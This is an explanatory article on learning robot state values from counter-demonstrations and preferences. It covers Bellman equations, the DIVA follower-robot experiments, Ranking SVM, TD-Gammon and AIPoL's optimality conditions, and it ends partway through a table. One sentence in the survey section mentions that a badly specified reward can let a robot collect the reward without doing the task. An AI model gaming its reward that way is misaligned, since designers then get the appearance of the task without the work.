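# Learning the value of robot states from designed experiments and preferences

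## What is the value of a state, and what can a designer tell a robot about it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot, or another program that acts, learns from its own trials which actions bring the most reward over time. The designer usually expresses the task as a reward, a number that is high when things go well and low when they go badly. An algorithm then works out the value of each situation, which is how good it is in the long run, and the robot moves towards situations with higher values.

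A good reward is hard to write by hand for many tasks, so researchers have looked for other ways to give a robot the same knowledge. A person can demonstrate the task or pick the better of two robot behaviours. A less familiar method starts the robot in a good situation and runs a poor controller, relying on the situation to get worse. For example, a bicycle that starts upright with nobody steering it will fall over. All of these methods use the same few definitions.

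### States, policies and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, divides time into steps. At each step, the robot observes a state, takes an action and enters a new state.

A state, $s$, is the robot's representation of everything about itself and its surroundings that matters for its next decision. A bicycle's state should include both its angle of lean and the rate at which that angle is changing, because a bicycle leaning at five degrees may be righting itself or falling. Once the present state and action are known, the earlier history should add nothing to a prediction of what comes next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter with the formal theory, calls this requirement the Markov property.

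The transition model, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states in one run of the robot, along with the actions if they were recorded. A reward function, $r(s)$, gives each state a number for how good it is to be there now.

Reward that lies in the future counts for less. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ times its face value. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards after this shrinking:

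$$G = r(s_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2) + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. Without discounting, the sum would be infinite, and we couldn't use it to compare two such futures.

The value of a state under a policy is the return that the robot can expect if it starts there and follows that policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G \mid s_0 = s,\ \pi \,\right]$$

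The function $V^*$ gives the value of each state under the best policy. It satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman optimality equation, by which the value of a state equals its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the best action leads:

$$V^*(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s')$$

The greedy policy picks, in each state, the action whose next state has the highest expected value:

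$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s')$$

When the values are right, a robot that greedily looks only one step ahead still makes the best choice in the long run, because $V^*$ already reflects everything that can follow.

### A robot in a corridor

In this example, a robot moves along a corridor of six squares with the goal at the right-hand end. It can step left, step right or stay where it is, and its steps never fail. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run; every other square gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

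From a square $n$ steps from the goal, the robot's best option is to walk straight there. It collects nothing on the way and a reward of 1 at the goal. The discount multiplies that reward by 0.9 for each step, so the square is worth $0.9^n$.

| Steps to the goal | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value under the best policy | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

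The Bellman equation holds in each column. Three steps away, for instance, the reward is 0 and the best next square is worth 0.81, so the value is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$.

Suppose the robot starts on that square and acts greedily. A step left leads to a square worth 0.656, staying keeps it at 0.729, and a step right leads to 0.81, so it steps right. It then compares 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9, and after that 0.81, 0.9 and 1. It steps right both times and reaches the square worth 1 without planning a route.

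A state's value depends on the robot's policy as well as on the state itself. If the robot tosses a coin at each step, moving right on heads and staying put on tails, each square is worth 9/11 of its right-hand neighbour, and the value of the square three steps out falls from 0.729 to about 0.548. The corridor is the same, but the delays reduce the robot's return.

Besides keeping sums finite, discounting makes squares closer to the goal worth more. With $\gamma = 1$, every square in the corridor is worth exactly 1, because the robot can always reach the goal eventually. Staying put then looks as good as stepping right, and a greedy robot may stand still forever. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets a puzzle of this kind, in which a maze robot earns 1 for escaping, with no discount, and its designer cannot see why it fails to improve.

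In Sutton and Barto's textbook, a state's value counts reward only from the next step onwards, so a square $n$ steps from the goal is worth $0.9^{n-1}$ and the finished run is worth 0. A greedy robot then has to add the reward for the step to the discounted value of the next state. In the formulas above, the reward belongs to the state the robot is already in, so it is the same for every action and the robot can ignore it when choosing an action.

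### Reward is about now, value is about what follows

In the corridor, five of the six squares have the same reward. A robot that moved to the neighbouring square with the highest reward would have no reason to prefer either direction until it was next to the goal. But the values rise with each step towards the goal.

Reward and value can also differ on a single square. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses a grid of 25 squares in which bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. One special square gives a reward of 10 and then moves the robot to the bottom edge. Another gives 5 and moves it somewhere safer. For a robot that wanders at random, with a discount factor of 0.9, the first square has a value of 8.8, less than its reward, because the robot will probably bump into the edge soon afterwards. The second has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward. Under the best policy, the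 values rise to 24.4 and 19.4 because the robot can keep coming back.

A value is a sum of rewards, so rewards come first logically. Yet *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same book, treats estimating values as the central problem of the field, because decisions depend on values and values are much harder to get than rewards. The Bellman equation gives one equation for every state, so in principle a computer can solve for all the values at once. That requires an exact transition model, states with the Markov property and a great deal of computation. Backgammon satisfies the first two conditions, but it has about $10^{20}$ states, so an exact solution would take thousands of years on the computers assumed in the book. A robot with joints and cameras usually meets none of the three conditions, so its designer settles for an approximation.

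Even with a perfect value function, the greedy policy needs the transition model to predict which state each action leads to. The table above ranks the squares but doesn't show which motor command leads to which square. If somebody swapped the wires for left and right, the values would stay correct, but a robot that relied on the old wiring would walk away from the goal.

The alternative is to store a value for each pair of state and action:

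$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s')$$

Three steps from the goal, stepping right has the value $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, staying has 0.656 and stepping left has 0.590. A robot with these numbers takes the action with the largest one and needs no model when it acts. However, the table is larger, with three entries for each square instead of one, and the robot must learn the effects of actions from experience, since the numbers now include them. If a method gives a robot only information about which states are good, someone must therefore also supply information about the effects of actions, as a model or as recorded actions.

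### Four things a designer can supply

Sebag, Akrour and colleagues (2016) compared the established approaches in *AIPOL*, a conference talk on learning from bad trajectories. Their table lists what the person supplies and what the robot learns in each approach. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the person designs the states, the actions and the reward, and the robot learns a policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, the person supplies trajectories, ideally optimal ones, and the algorithm recovers a reward from them before it learns to act. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the person ranks trajectories, and the algorithm learns to estimate their return. Sebag and colleagues then proposed an approach that requires less of the person, who need only know what can go wrong.

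That makes four sources, and they divide the labour differently.

With a reward function, the designer does the work at the start and the computer does the rest. In the corridor, the designer writes a 1 and five zeros. Writing a reward function for a kitchen takes longer, and Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) warn in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that small changes to the numbers can make the robot behave very differently, or collect the reward without doing the task.

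Good demonstrations have to come from a person who can already do the task, so if nobody can steer the robot well, the algorithm has nothing to learn from. When there are demonstrations, the algorithm has to find a reward that would explain them and then find a policy for that reward.

A person making comparisons has to recognise better behaviour but doesn't have to produce it. The robot generates the candidates, and the person chooses between two states, two actions or two whole trajectories. Wirth and colleagues point out that whole trajectories are the easiest for the person to judge, but the algorithm then has to work out which moments made the chosen trajectory better.

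A designer who knows what goes wrong only needs to supply a starting state and a poor controller. If the corridor robot starts on the goal square with a controller that always steps left, it passes through squares worth 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on down to 0.590. The order in which it visits the six squares gives 15 correct comparisons without anyone having to judge them. Wirth and colleagues mention an early use in which one robot follows another and gradually loses it.

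These sources also differ in whether they provide information about reward or value. A written reward and a reward inferred from a demonstration both describe the present moment, so someone still has to compute the values. A trajectory that gets steadily worse provides information about value directly. Sebag and colleagues consider this an advantage because a robot with a transition model can act greedily on what it has learned, without the usual reinforcement learning. Comparisons can provide either kind of information. A person who says that one state is better than another may mean that it is more pleasant now or that it can lead to better things later, and the greedy policy needs the second kind of judgment.

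### Each source is evidence, read through an assumption

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. The choice of source matters for alignment because each of the four sources provides only evidence of the designer's wishes, and the algorithm needs an assumption to infer those wishes from it.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) generalises this by treating whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and it assumes that the person tends to choose options with a higher intended reward. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. Switching the robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. A handwritten reward function is also a choice. The designer chose it because it produced good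 behaviour in the situations they had in mind, so a robot should not treat it as correct in other situations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same model to demonstrations, comparisons and the off switch.

In the corridor, the reward an algorithm infers can depend heavily on how it assumes people demonstrate. Suppose a person steers the robot to the right and stops one square short of the goal. From this recording, an algorithm that assumes people demonstrate perfectly must infer that the person wanted that square, while one that assumes people get bored or slip would still infer that the goal is more likely. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out that, in general, many pairings of a reward with a way of acting on it explain the same behaviour, and that preferring simple explanations does not reliably identify the true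 pairing.

A flawless demonstration can also fit more than one reward. Walking straight to the goal is the best policy whether the robot gets a reward of 1 at the goal or a penalty of 1 for each step outside it. With a side door that ends the run and gives no reward, the first robot would walk past the door, but the second would leave through it to stop the penalties. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse both problems mathematically in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They expect any workable model of how human wishes lead to human behaviour to be wrong to some degree, so the practical question is how much error the inference can tolerate.

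Some of these assumptions are easy to overlook. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling imperfect people assumes their policy is fixed over time, which is false of anyone still learning the task. A designer who relies on knowledge of what goes wrong also assumes that the robot's situation gets worse throughout the trial. But a controller that moves at random will sometimes step back towards the goal, and each such step puts a pair of states in the wrong order. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

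Recent evidence from robotics suggests that the choice of source matters in practice. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models, which are programs that use video to score how well a robot carries out a written instruction. They compared how the scores and human evaluators ranked pairs of real robot runs. The rankings matched on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent for tool use. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In a separate trial, a robot that had to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models still gave it high scores.

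Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failures in the data. Robot failures take time to collect and can damage hardware, and people who assemble public datasets tend to filter them out, so the models learn what progress looks like but very little about what spoils it. When the researchers gave one of the models videos of real failures as examples, its rankings moved closer to the human ones and it made fewer serious false approvals. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the result covers only one model.

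## How can a simple experiment show which states are better?

Robot failures are scarce in public datasets, but a designer can produce them on purpose. In a designed experiment, the designer chooses a robot's starting state and controller so that the order in which the robot visits states shows which are better. In *Direct Value Learning* (2012), Meunier, Deguchi and colleagues used such experiments to teach one robot to follow another. They called the method DIVA, for Direct Value Learning for Reinforcement Learning, and presented the work as a proof of principle. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier published it in *Preference Learning* (2012), among the papers of a workshop in Montpellier.

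Three of the six authors had already worked on learning for robot swarms. A person may know how a swarm should behave as a whole without being able to describe what each robot should do, let alone demonstrate it.

### Two robots drive straight ahead

The experimenter places the follower directly behind the leader and runs both robots on the same controller, which ignores the camera and drives the left and right wheels equally. With perfect wheels, the follower would stay behind the leader indefinitely. Real wheels are slightly out of calibration and slip by different amounts, so both robots veer off the straight line, almost certainly in different ways. The follower lost the leader after an average of 52.7 time steps, give or take 20.6, or roughly 26 seconds at about half a second per step.

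Meunier and colleagues trace the idea to Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will. In their version, a robot in a good situation tends to end up in a worse one under most policies. They therefore treat each state in a run as better than all the states after it.

A counter-demonstration is a trajectory along which $V^*$ falls at every step. Mayeur, Akrour and Sebag (2014), in *Direct Value Learning*, call it a Murphy State Sequence. Their paper reuses the earlier paper's title and the name DIVA, but tests the idea on a simulated car and bicycle. The follower's runs fit the definition only roughly, because the leader may stay in the middle of the picture for many steps, and a robot that has veered left can veer right again. The learning method therefore has to work even when some pairs of states are in the wrong order.

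### From an ordered run to a value function

DIVA uses a very simple kind of value function, a weighted sum. If a state is a list of $d$ numbers, its estimated value is

$$\hat V(s) = \langle w, s \rangle = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_d s_d$$

Learning means finding weights $w$ that give earlier states higher values than later ones. With $K$ runs, and with $s_t^{(i)}$ for the state at step $t$ of run $i$, the problem is to minimise

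$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{t<t'} \xi^{(i)}_{t,t'}$$

subject to, for every run and every pair of steps $t < t'$,

$$\langle w, s_t^{(i)} \rangle \;\ge\; \langle w, s_{t'}^{(i)} \rangle + 1 - \xi^{(i)}_{t,t'}, \qquad \xi^{(i)}_{t,t'} \ge 0$$

Each state's value should be at least 1 higher than the value of every later state in the same run. Without this gap, called the margin, the algorithm could satisfy every constraint by setting all the weights to 0, which would give every state the same value.

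The slack variable $\xi$ is the amount by which a pair falls short of the margin. A pair with a slack between 0 and 1 is in the right order but too close together, and a pair with a slack above 1 is in the wrong order. The constant $C$ sets how heavily slack is penalised, and the regularisation term $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ penalises large weights. Among weights that order the runs equally well, the algorithm picks the smallest, which are less likely to depend on chance details of the recording.

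In a single run through the states (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), each step lowers the first number by 0.5 and raises the second by 0.5, so the value drops by $0.5\,(w_1 - w_2)$. For the drop to be at least 1, $w_1 - w_2$ must be at least 2. The smallest weights with that difference are $w = (1, -1)$, and they give the three states the values 1, 0 and −1. The values of the first and last states differ by 2, which is more than the margin requires.

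These values have the right order, but they are not discounted returns. $\hat V$ is a pseudo-value function, meant to rank states in the same order as $V^*$ but not necessarily to match its values. If the robot knows exactly where each action leads, the greedy policy depends only on this order.

The algorithm finds the weights (1, −1) when $C$ is 1 or more. With $C = 0.75$, the penalty on slack is low enough that the algorithm shrinks the weights to (0.75, −0.75). The values of neighbouring states then differ by 0.75 and each of those two pairs has a slack of 0.25, but the order is still right.

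If the robot drifts back at the end, (0.5, 0.5) appears again as a fourth state. The method wrongly ranks this state below (0, 1). It also ranks it below its own earlier occurrence, which no weights can reproduce. With $C$ at 1 or more, the best weights are still (1, −1). The two bad pairs have a total slack of 3, but reducing it would add even more slack to the four good pairs.

Research on web search had produced the same optimisation problem a decade earlier. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims wanted to use the links people click to learn how to rank pages. A click is a poor measure of a page's absolute relevance, because people choose the most promising of the few links they look at. In one set of data, the average rank of the clicked links was almost the same for three search methods of clearly different quality. But somebody who skips the second link and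 clicks on the third has probably judged the third to be better.

Joachims's Ranking SVM algorithm turns such pairs into constraints with a margin and slack. It is named after the support vector machine, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes. The algorithm treats the difference between the two items in each pair as a single example, and the weights should give that difference a score of at least 1. Slack is the amount by which the score falls short. Finding the weights that put the fewest pairs in the wrong order is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm minimises the total slack, which is never smaller than the number of pairs in the wrong order. DIVA uses order in time instead of clicks.

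Meunier and colleagues recorded eleven runs of 128 steps, starting at various places in their laboratory. Each run contains 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 ordered pairs of states, so the eleven runs yield 89,408. The slides of a master's course, *Robotique et agents autonomes* (Atif and Sebag, 2013), give 64 steps per run instead, which would make 22,176 pairs. Either number is manageable. Meunier and colleagues cite an algorithm from Joachims's *Training Linear SVMs in Linear Time*, whose running time on ranking problems grows only slightly faster than the number of examples.

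The course slides also show constraints only between neighbouring states. If every constraint had to hold exactly, leaving out the other pairs would make no difference, because gaps of at least 1 between neighbours guarantee a gap of at least 1 between any two states. When slack is allowed, the distant pairs matter. Two images taken half a second apart can look nearly alike, and only large weights could separate them by the full margin, so accepting the slack may be better. An image from the start of a run usually differs much more from one near the end, so comparing them gives more information about which weights to raise.

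### What the follower sees

The follower has a monochrome camera with 320 × 240 pixels, so each raw image consists of 76,800 numbers. The robot's onboard computer runs SURF (speeded up robust features), an algorithm that finds distinctive points in an image. The computer then divides the image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and counts the distinctive points in each block. There are 80 × 60 blocks, so the state is a list of 4,800 counts. The team also tried blocks 1, 2 and 16 pixels wide, but 4 worked best. SURF is so slow on this computer that the robot can process only two images per second.

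Nobody tells the robot which of these points belong to the leader. The value function has one weight for each block, so it can only learn in which parts of the picture distinctive points tend to indicate a good situation. Meunier and colleagues consider it a main attraction of DIVA that the designer doesn't have to program how to recognise the leader.

A single image doesn't show the full state, such as which way the leader is turning or what is outside the camera's view. With 4,800 weights and only 1,408 training images, many different sets of weights could probably put the images in order, including some that rely on a particular chair. Regularisation helps with this, and so does varying the starting places, because the background then changes from run to run while the leader always starts in the same part of the picture.

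The length of the runs also adds noise. If the follower loses the leader after about 53 steps and never sees it again, the last 75 images of a run show only the laboratory. Those images form about 2,800 of the run's 8,128 pairs, so in roughly a third of its comparisons the algorithm has to treat one view of the laboratory as better than another.

### How shifting an image replaces a transition model

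The follower also needed a transition model to act greedily on these values. Meunier and colleagues had no simulator of their laboratory, which was full of tables, chairs, feet and moving obstacles. They gave the follower three actions (ahead, left and right) and a crude way to estimate how each would have changed the camera image.

Suppose the robot has just driven ahead and now sees the image $s_t$. If it had turned right instead, it would be seeing roughly the same scene, but further to the left in the picture. The estimate is therefore the current image with every column moved to the left by $\Delta = 64$ pixels, a fifth of its width:

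$$\hat s_{\text{Right}}[i, j] = s_t[\,(i + \Delta) \bmod n_w,\; j\,]$$

Here $i$ is the column, $j$ is the row and $n_w$ is the width of the image. A real right turn would bring something new into view on the right. The current image doesn't show what that is, so the formula fills the gap with the columns that dropped off on the left. For a left turn, the shift goes the other way. If the robot's last action was a left turn, the image for driving ahead is one shift away and the image for turning right is two.

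The controller then works in four steps:

1. It takes the current image, which shows the result of the last action.
2. It shifts this image to estimate what the other two actions would have shown.
3. It computes $\hat V$ for all three images and finds the action with the highest value.
4. It carries out that action now.

The comparison shows which action would have been best half a second ago, but the robot has to act in the present. Meunier and colleagues therefore assume continuity, meaning that the surroundings change gradually enough for the action that was best a moment ago to still be the best one. One advantage of the delay is that if another robot has just come into view, it appears in all three images, whereas a prediction from the previous image would have missed it.

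Suppose that an image is divided into a single row of five blocks with learned weights of 0, 1, 3, 1 and 0, and that the leader produces five distinctive points in the fourth block, right of centre. Driving ahead keeps the leader in that block, for a value of 5 × 1 = 5. Turning right would put the leader in the middle block, for a value of 5 × 3 = 15, and turning left would put it in the last block, for a value of 0. The robot therefore turns right, towards the leader.

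The wrapped columns are harmless only if the weights at the edges are small. When the leader is in the first block, a right turn would in reality take it out of view, but the formula moves it to the fifth block. That block has a weight of 0, so the robot correctly turns left. If the weight were 4, the wrapped leader would be worth 20 and the robot would turn right, away from the leader. Meunier and colleagues checked for this problem and found that the learned weights were highest in the upper centre of the image, where the leader appears at the start of each training run, and fell towards the left and right edges. The lower part of the image hardly mattered.

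Shifting an image sideways doesn't change the size of anything in it, so the three candidate images all show the leader at the same distance. The training runs may contain information about distance, but this controller uses the value function only to steer.

### Five runs behind a leader that turns

For the tests, the researchers gave the leader a controller that avoids obstacles, which let it run for a couple of hundred steps before they stopped it. The controller also made the follower's task harder, because the leader could now turn abruptly, whereas in training it had only drifted gently off course. The follower therefore met situations that its training runs did not represent well, a weakness the authors acknowledge.

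They compared three versions of the method:

- **DIVA** learned from the eleven runs as described above.
- **NOISY-DIVA** learned from runs with corrupted starts. The recording began before the follower was behind the leader, so the supposedly best states were pictures of things like a whiteboard or an author's feet.
- **REG-DIVA** used regression, which fits a function to numerical labels. The label for every state was minus its time step, so the state at step 40 of any run had a target value of −40.

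Each of the three versions controlled the follower in five runs, and all three used the same starting places. Whenever the follower lost the leader, an experimenter put it back and the run continued, so a run could contain several stretches of following. DIVA did best, followed by NOISY-DIVA and then the regression version. The follower stayed with the leader for over 60 steps, or about half a minute, in about 40 per cent of cases. Some stretches were very short because the leader soon met an obstacle and turned quickly.

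Meunier and colleagues compare this 40 per cent with the 52.7 (±20.6) steps after which the follower lost the leader in training, but the first figure is a share of cases and the second is an average. If the ±20.6 is a standard deviation and the training times followed a bell curve, about 36 per cent of the training runs would also have lasted longer than 60 steps. That would mean a follower that ignored its camera did nearly as well by this measure, although its leader wasn't turning. The researchers don't report how long such a follower would last behind the turning leader, so we can't tell how much the learned controller helped.

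Five runs are enough to show that the whole chain, from blind driving to camera-based steering, can work on a real robot in a cluttered room, but not to measure how well it works or to rank the three versions if the differences are small. Stretches from the same run share a starting place and a leader's path, so counting them separately overstates the sample size.

The researchers also tested the method on the training data. They left out each of the eleven runs in turn, learned a value function from the other ten and applied it to the missing run. With DIVA and NOISY-DIVA, the estimated value usually fell quickly as the run went on. In a few runs it stayed high for longer, and the images showed that the robots in those runs had drifted apart late. This match between the estimates and the images is better evidence than the 40 per cent, because it suggests that the function responds to the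 camera images and doesn't merely reproduce the passage of time. The regression version was more erratic.

They also compared the action each controller would have chosen in the missing run with their own reading of the images. The controllers generally chose sensible actions while the leader was in view but became chaotic once it was gone. This is expected because no training run shows a follower finding its leader again.

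### Why the order in a run is safer than the clock

Regression on time assumes more than the experiment supports. It requires step 50 to have the same value in every run, although by then one follower may have lost the leader while another is still right behind it. Ranking only requires step 50 to be worse than step 49 of the same run, and doesn't compare different runs.

A small example shows the damage. Suppose the state is just the leader's distance from the centre of the picture, in whole units, and the algorithm can choose a separate value for each distance. In one run, the leader moves outwards through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the other, it stays at 0 for four steps and then moves to 1. The labels in both runs are 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4. Ordinary least-squares regression gives each distance the average of its labels.

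| Distance from the centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the first run | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Labels in the second run | 0, −1, −2, −3 | −4 | none | none | none |
| Value from regression | −1.2 | −2.5 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

Regression makes a distance of 2 look better than a distance of 1, because the second follower happened to reach a distance of 1 late. Ranking avoids this mistake because all ten pairs in the first run favour smaller distances, as do the four pairs in the second run that compare 0 with 1. The other six pairs in the second run compare identical states, so each has a slack of 1 whatever the weights are and doesn't affect the result.

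The same reasoning helps explain why corrupted starts did limited harm. If a recording begins ten steps early, the ten irrelevant images rank highest, and any comparison with them may mislead. But the remaining states are still in the right order relative to each other. With regression, the ten extra steps would also lower the label of every later state by 10.

### The comparison with TD-Gammon

Meunier and colleagues name a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, as one of their main inspirations. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes how the program learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. A neural network estimates the expected result $Y_t$ of the position at step $t$. After each move, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that this estimate comes closer to the next one:

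$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t) \sum_{k=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-k}\, \nabla_w Y_k$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ shows how each weight affects an estimate, and $\lambda$ controls how far the correction reaches back to earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$. Over many games, information about wins and losses spreads from the final positions to earlier ones.

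DIVA and TD-Gammon both learn a value function from sequences of states, but they use different information. Meunier and colleagues describe TD-Gammon as fixing only the first and last values of a game, at ½ for the neutral opening and 1 or 0 for a win or a loss, and filling in the rest with a preference for smooth changes. In Tesauro's description, only the final result is given, and the network has to learn the value of the opening like any other. DIVA fixes no values and instead constrains every pair of states within a run. It also allows some runs to end worse than others, whereas TD-Gammon gives the same value to all final positions with the same result.

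A 128-step run therefore gives DIVA 8,128 comparisons, while a game gives TD-Gammon a single result. But the result of a game is known for certain, whereas DIVA's comparisons are reliable only to the extent that the states really did keep getting worse during the run.

TD-Gammon can learn from so little information per game because games are easy to simulate. Tesauro's best network without handcrafted features played 200,000 of them. DIVA's eleven runs amount to about twelve minutes of driving. Robot experiments take the experimenter's time and wear out the machine, and Meunier and colleagues warn that simulated robots often behave differently from real ones. TD-Gammon also doesn't have to learn how motor commands change the world, which is the problem the image shift is meant to solve. Tesauro points out that choosing a move in a game is the same as choosing the next position.

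TD-Gammon also offers some support for relying on the order of estimates. Tesauro reports that its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while strong play depends on much finer distinctions. The program still chose well because it compared positions that were all one move away from the same position. These positions were similar, so the errors in their estimates were also similar and largely cancelled out. DIVA's controller also compares similar inputs, three versions of a single image, but nobody has measured whether its errors cancel in the same way.

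### A handwritten controller, and docking

Meunier and colleagues call their learned value function "mildly competent" and concede that somebody could easily have written a comparable controller by hand. They reply that, in their experience with students, each improvement to a handwritten controller takes more work than the last. A learned controller might instead improve as the designer adds more runs, but the five test runs provide no evidence for or against that claim.

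To find out, they had begun adding the recordings with the turning leader to the training set, which would cover the abrupt turns missing from the original runs. But the follower in those recordings tries to correct its course, so its situation doesn't get steadily worse, and the assumption behind the ranking becomes less reliable.

They also proposed to use DIVA for docking, in which the robots of a swarm attach themselves to one another. Docking takes precision but undocking doesn't, so an experimenter would start with the robots attached, then have them undock and wander off. The first state would again be the best, and each run would supply thousands of comparisons without anyone having to demonstrate a successful approach. They did not test this. A docking robot has to judge whether it is getting closer, so it would need a better transition model than the follower's, which moves the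 image sideways and can't show a change in distance.

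## When is the order of states enough to choose the right action?

The follower robot scored three camera images and took the action whose image scored highest. The size of the gaps between scores didn't matter. Sebag and colleagues developed this idea into a method called AIPoL (Anti-Imitation Policy Learning) and stated conditions under which choosing actions this way is optimal. Their result for actions with deterministic effects holds with one small restriction. Their result for actions whose effects depend on chance is false as stated, but it can be repaired.

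### Scores that only need the right winner

AIPoL starts from a set $\mathcal{E}$ of counter-demonstrations, sequences of states in which $V^*(s_i) > V^*(s_j)$ whenever $i < j$. From these it learns the pseudo-value function

$$\hat U = \arg\min_U \left\{ \text{Loss}(U, \mathcal{E}) + \mathcal{R}(U) \right\}$$

As in DIVA, the loss is the total slack and $\mathcal{R}$ is a regularisation term. Neither contains a reward.

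An order-preserving change replaces every score $x$ with $g(x)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing, so it can change the gaps between scores but not their order. In the corridor, a square $n$ steps from the goal has the value $0.9^n$, which we could replace with $-n$. Three steps from the goal, the robot would then compare −4, −3 and −2 instead of 0.656, 0.729 and 0.81, and it would still step right. Mayeur and colleagues call two functions rank-invariant equivalent if they are related in this way.

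Sebag and colleagues took the idea from energy-based learning. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes this family of methods. An energy function $E(Y, X)$ gives a number to each pair of an input $X$ and a possible answer $Y$, and the program picks the answer with the lowest energy. If the program steers a robot, $X$ might be a camera image and $Y$ one of "left", "right" and "straight on". The correct answer must have the lowest energy, but how much higher the other energies are doesn't matter. AIPoL reverses the sign and looks for the highest score.

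LeCun and colleagues also warn that energies are uncalibrated, meaning their units are arbitrary. A program can compare the energies of two answers to the same question, but it can't safely add them to numbers from another system. Pseudo-values have the same limitation when a decision requires adding or averaging them.

### When every action has a certain effect

Proposition 1 in the AIPoL work covers deterministic transitions, where each action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the same next state, $s'_{s,a}$. If $\hat U$ puts all states in the same order as $V^*$, the greedy policy based on $\hat U$ is optimal.

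To prove it, start from the Bellman equation, which becomes

$$V^*(s) = r(s) + \gamma \max_a V^*(s'_{s,a})$$

The reward $r(s)$ and the discount $\gamma$ are the same for every action, so a best action is one that leads to a state with the highest $V^*$. Let $a$ be the action that the greedy policy picks using $\hat U$. Because $\hat U$ and $V^*$ order the states the same way, if another action $b$ led to a state with a higher $V^*$, that state would also have a higher $\hat U$. The greedy policy would then not have picked $a$. So $a$ achieves the maximum in the Bellman equation.

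This is true in every state the robot visits, so we can apply the equation repeatedly along its path:

$$V^*(s_0) = r(s_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1) + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r(s_{n-1}) + \gamma^n V^*(s_n)$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the last term goes to zero as $n$ grows. The robot's return therefore equals $V^*(s_0)$, the best possible return.

Sebag and colleagues also allow $\gamma = 1$. The last step of the proof can fail in that case, as it does for the robot that stands still in the undiscounted corridor. The proposition needs $\gamma < 1$ or some other guarantee that the robot eventually collects its reward.

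The proof also assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Suppose driving leads to a state worth 10 but carries a fuel penalty of 3, while coasting leads to a state worth 8 and has no penalty. With $\gamma = 0.9$, driving is worth $9 - 3 = 6$ and coasting is worth 7.2, so coasting is better even though it leads to the worse state. A robot that has learned $V^*$ can subtract the fuel penalty before it compares the actions. With pseudo-values of 100 and 80, however, the same subtraction gives 87 for driving and 72 for coasting, so the robot drives. The designer can avoid this error by recording the last action in the state and applying its penalty there, which makes the penalty part of the next state's value.

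Research on planning supports using the order of states. A planner searches for a sequence of actions with known effects, guided by a heuristic, a function that scores how promising each state is. In *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics*, Garrett, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2016) found that, on problems from a planning competition, heuristics trained with a Ranking SVM outperformed those trained by regression. In *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal*, Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues (2023) report the same advantage for ranking in all eight domains they tested.

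Action costs matter in planning too. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the best heuristic score, so it depends only on the order of the scores. A* adds the cost of reaching each state to its score, so multiplying all the heuristic scores by ten can change which state it continues from. Chrestien and colleagues therefore train the heuristic for A* to put the sums of cost and score in the right order.

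### Chance makes the gaps matter

Suppose three states have $V^*$ values of 0, 6 and 10. One action always leads to the state worth 6. The other leads to the worst or the best state with equal probability, so its expected value is 5 and the first action is better.

Replacing the values with pseudo-values of 0, 4 and 10 keeps the order the same. But the sure action then scores 4 and the gamble still scores 5, so the greedy policy gambles.

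| | Worst state | Middle state | Best state | Sure action | Even gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V^*$ | 0 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
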